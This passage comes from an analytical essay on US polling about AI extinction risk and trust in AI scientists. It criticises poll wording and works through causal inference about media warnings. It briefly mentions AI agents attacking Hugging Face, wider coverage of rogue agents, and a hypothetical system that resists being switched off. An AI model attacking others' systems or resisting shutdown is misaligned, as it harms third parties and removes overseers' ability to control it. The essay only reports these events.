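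Americans are also less optimistic about AI than people in some other countries. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites a 2025 Stanford report that found more than 80 percent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Worry about jobs is more widespread. A Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about both jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

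### From 27 percent to 73 percent

The share of Americans who appear to worry about extinction depends heavily on the question. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* covered a late 2024 survey that asked 1,110 adults about the same possibility. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. That summer, The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 voters how likely AI was to cause extinction. The latest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026.

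| Date | Poll | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | MarketingProfs | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Think extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

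The last two polls were only about four months apart. Some opinions may have changed because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but wording probably explains most of the difference. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Something that "could potentially threaten" survival can be very unlikely. Under Price's rule, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent has good reason to be very concerned but would still not call extinction likely.

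The 73 percent is therefore weak evidence of what probability people have in mind. Questions about likelihood have their own problems. In 2023, YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons. But 25 percent said the same about an alien invasion. Some respondents may have judged likelihood by how easily examples came to mind, which is known as the availability heuristic.

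Asking people "how concerned" they are about the end of humanity may push them towards expressing concern, because they may feel that such a serious question calls for it. In the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, one commenter described YouGov as reputable but thought its wording probably biased the results.

Headlines can make concern sound stronger still. On 16 September 2026, Common Dreams ran *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), while The Express Tribune ran *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and mentioned a "moderate risk" under the headline. People can be concerned without being afraid. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 47 percent chose "concerned" and only 23 percent chose "scared".

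### Questions that merge the dangers

Quinnipiac's question about survival also combines misuse with misalignment. One person might be thinking of a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, and another of a system that resists being switched off. Both would answer "very concerned" and count towards the 73 percent.

People can read AP-NORC's item on "keeping AI under human control" in several ways, though it seems to be about loss of control. The eight in ten who gave it a high priority are not all worried about an AI that nobody can stop. A fraudster's chatbot is already under human control, but someone worried about fraud might still call human control extremely important, meaning that the government should have a say in how people use AI. Someone else might want a doctor to approve a diagnosis made by software.

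Quinnipiac asked in another question which of the two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12 percent offered no opinion, and 2 percent said neither would happen. These results fit the content analyses, in which misuse appeared in the news far more often than failures of AI systems. They also fit AI Impacts' small experiment with arguments about extinction.

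Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. That goes too far, because the question did not measure how worried anyone was. Someone who is terrified of both criminals using AI and autonomous agents, but slightly more of the criminals, counts the same as someone who thinks autonomous agents are a fantasy. Asking people to rate their worry about each threat separately would have distinguished the two.

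The question also does not show that people can tell misuse from misalignment without help, because the pollster has already drawn the distinction for them. The phrase "autonomous AI agents doing harm" leaves open why the agents do it. A respondent might imagine a system that has learned the wrong goal, a machine that hates people, or an agent that a hostile government has sent to attack a power station.

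Asking people how much they know about AI doesn't help much either, because their answers measure confidence. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45 percent felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, almost the same as the 47 percent a year earlier. The AI experts in Field's survey would presumably have rated themselves highly too, yet most barely knew the argument about sub-goals.

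A question about whether people have heard of "alignment" would have a similar weakness, since some would say yes while thinking of car tyres, as Nerlich might once have done. A better survey would describe the boat in the lagoon and ask people to explain in their own words what went wrong. Coders could then count how many blamed the score, blamed a malicious programmer, or thought the boat had become conscious. This costs more than a multiple-choice question, which may be one reason pollsters prefer to ask about concern.

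Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But supporting a remedy does not show that people understand the risk any more than being concerned about it does.

### How people rate AI scientists

Research on trust in scientists usually covers scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) also covers AI scientists and climate scientists. A random panel of Americans rated each group on 13 items, each on a five-point scale. The researchers asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025, with between 1,538 and 1,716 people each time. The table shows five of the items, and higher scores are more favourable.

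| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' low overall rating mainly to unintended consequences, the measure on which they scored worst. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by about as much on trustworthiness (0.59 points) as on unintended consequences (0.52 points). People seem to doubt AI scientists' honesty or motives as well as their foresight, and to doubt their competence much less.

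The worry about unintended consequences doesn't show that people understand misalignment, because the item is far too broad. Job losses, deepfakes and students who no longer write their own essays are also unintended consequences of AI research. A person can give AI scientists a low score on it without knowing how a system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

"AI scientists" is a vague term. Some respondents may have thought of university researchers and others of Sam Altman. If they thought of company leaders, that could explain the low trust, since only 24 percent of people in Quinnipiac's September poll had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The ratings don't show what people think of Hinton, whom they might trust more because he left a company or less because he helped build the technology.

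Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of climate scientists or scientists in general. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

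Concern about AI ending humanity has become more politically divided since 2023. That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

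These later polls asked about the risks rather than the scientists, so ratings of AI scientists may not have divided in the same way. Democrats and Republicans also still agree on some questions. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, even though the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was moving too fast. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China, and this may have made the pace of AI a more partisan subject than human control of it.

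### A widespread worry but a low priority

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31 percent were confident AI would benefit humanity. Women and people with lower incomes were more concerned about its harms. Yet respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

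The ranking may understate how much AI matters to the public, because someone who fears losing a job to AI could reasonably choose unemployment instead of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures making life less secure. This conclusion is convenient for campaigners, but it is also a sensible reading of the answers.

A year later, AI was still a low priority for voters in the United States. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. At least 21 percent therefore held that view but ranked two other issues higher. Perhaps they saw extinction as distant or beyond the reach of politics. They may also have meant something less probable than the word "likely" suggests.

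The Argument's pollsters worried that it would take a crisis to change AI's low ranking. They compared AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion had always been unpopular, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The comparison suggests that a low ranking is a poor predictor of how voters would react to a disaster. The poll preceded the Hugging Face attack, which was serious but did no harm that most voters would have noticed in their own lives.

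### Polls before and after the warnings

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 how they feel about AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
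| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Warnings from famous scientists may have contributed to the one big jump, but an annual survey cannot separate their effect from that of ChatGPT's spread. Pew carried out the 2022 survey that December and the next one in the summer of 2023. Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement on extinction came in between, but those were also the first months in which large numbers of people used ChatGPT, read about students cheating with it and wondered what it would do to their jobs.

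The overall figure hardly moved after 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups were exposed to the same headlines about the godfather of AI, so the headlines alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Worry about work fits the rise among younger adults better. The share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. However, that share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, while their general concern was falling.

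The polls show no sign of a lasting rise in concern about extinction after May 2023. YouGov's figure was 46 percent shortly before Hinton's resignation, and the late 2024 survey in MarketingProfs found 36 percent. The earlier poll is an imperfect baseline because it came within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which may already have raised concern. Concern could also have risen briefly in the summer of 2023 and fallen again before the second survey.

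Trippenbach and colleagues report low search figures for "AI extinction", with little sign of a brief rise in interest even around the British AI summit of November 2023. Search data might catch such a rise, but search charts usually show interest relative to the highest point, so a later surge can make earlier interest look smaller than it was. People who had just read an article about Hinton may also have felt no need to search for more. The data end in 2025, so they don't cover reactions to the events of 2026.

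YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025, starting the day after the superintelligence statement came out. According to Android Central, most expected AI to surpass ordinary people's abilities, and perhaps one day to destroy humanity. The poll cannot show whether Harry, Meghan and the other signatories changed anyone's mind, because YouGov did not ask the same questions in September.

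Quinnipiac repeated one question in 2026. In March, 55 percent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 percent did. The Hugging Face attack and much coverage of rogue agents came between the two polls. Those events may have affected people's fears for humanity more than their expectations for daily life, since someone can like using a chatbot at work and still worry about where AI is heading. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are about the end of humanity, but they compare 2023 with 2026, which is too long a period to attribute any change to one warning.

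Some politicians are sure that warnings have had an effect. In early 2026, David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said AI company chiefs were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", Axios reported. Pew's overall figure gives his claim little support, since it was practically the same in June 2026 as in 2023. The claim would be easier to defend if he meant young people, though the chiefs he had in mind were talking largely about jobs.

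### Why the order of events is not enough

Even a clear rise in public worry right after a warning would not prove that the warning caused it, because both might have the same cause. Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI would surpass people as he watched chatbots improve, and millions of people were trying the same chatbots. The public could have become more worried at about the same time as Hinton without hearing his warning.

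The timing of polls can also mislead. Pollsters tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news. Quinnipiac, for example, introduced its September results with a reference to recent warnings about rogue agents. If pollsters ask only after alarming events, they will find high concern every time and have no results from quieter months for comparison. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-term data on public opinion about AI are rare.

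A panel removes some of this uncertainty by questioning the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 1,241 Americans interviewed in February or March and again in June or July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by about 12 points, and this rise can't be due to interviewing a different mix of people. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

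The panel data still cannot show why people turned against data centres, because they don't include what those people had read. Respondents said how much they had heard about AI, but "a great deal" could mean a week of stories about electricity bills or a long interview with Hinton.

Walter and colleagues compared people's ratings of scientists with their media habits. A statistical model based on political ideology and the kinds of outlet people used explained 49 percent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, but only 7 percent for AI scientists in 2025. The AI figure may be low because different outlets gave similar impressions of AI, or because the study measured media habits in March 2023, before most of the famous warnings and nearly two years before the 2025 ratings. The researchers knew which kinds of outlet people used but not which articles they had seen, and said that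 future research should test whether media exposure affected the ratings.

A better study would track what people read and code each article for whether it named a famous scientist, explained a mechanism or separated misuse from misalignment. Boukes did something similar for Dutch news about the economic crisis. Suppose such a panel had been running in May 2023 and produced these invented figures:

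| | Concerned before | Concerned after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read about Hinton's warning | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Did not read about it | 40% | 47% | +7 |

Before the article, readers were 10 points more concerned than non-readers because people who follow AI news were already more worried. Concern then rose by 10 points among readers and 7 among non-readers, so the best estimate of the article's effect is 3 points. A poll taken only afterwards would show a 13-point gap between the two groups.

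That estimate could still be wrong. Readers may also have used ChatGPT more than non-readers and grown more worried because of it, in which case the estimate would overstate the article's effect. If readers told their friends about Hinton, some non-readers would have become concerned too, and the estimate would understate the effect. The same may have happened with *The Day After*. Several rounds of interviews before the warning would help show whether concern had been changing at the same rate in both groups until then.

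If researchers also asked people in each round to explain what went wrong with the boat, they could use the same panel to test whether readers who saw Hinton's argument about sub-goals understood the danger better than readers who saw only his name and a prediction of doom.
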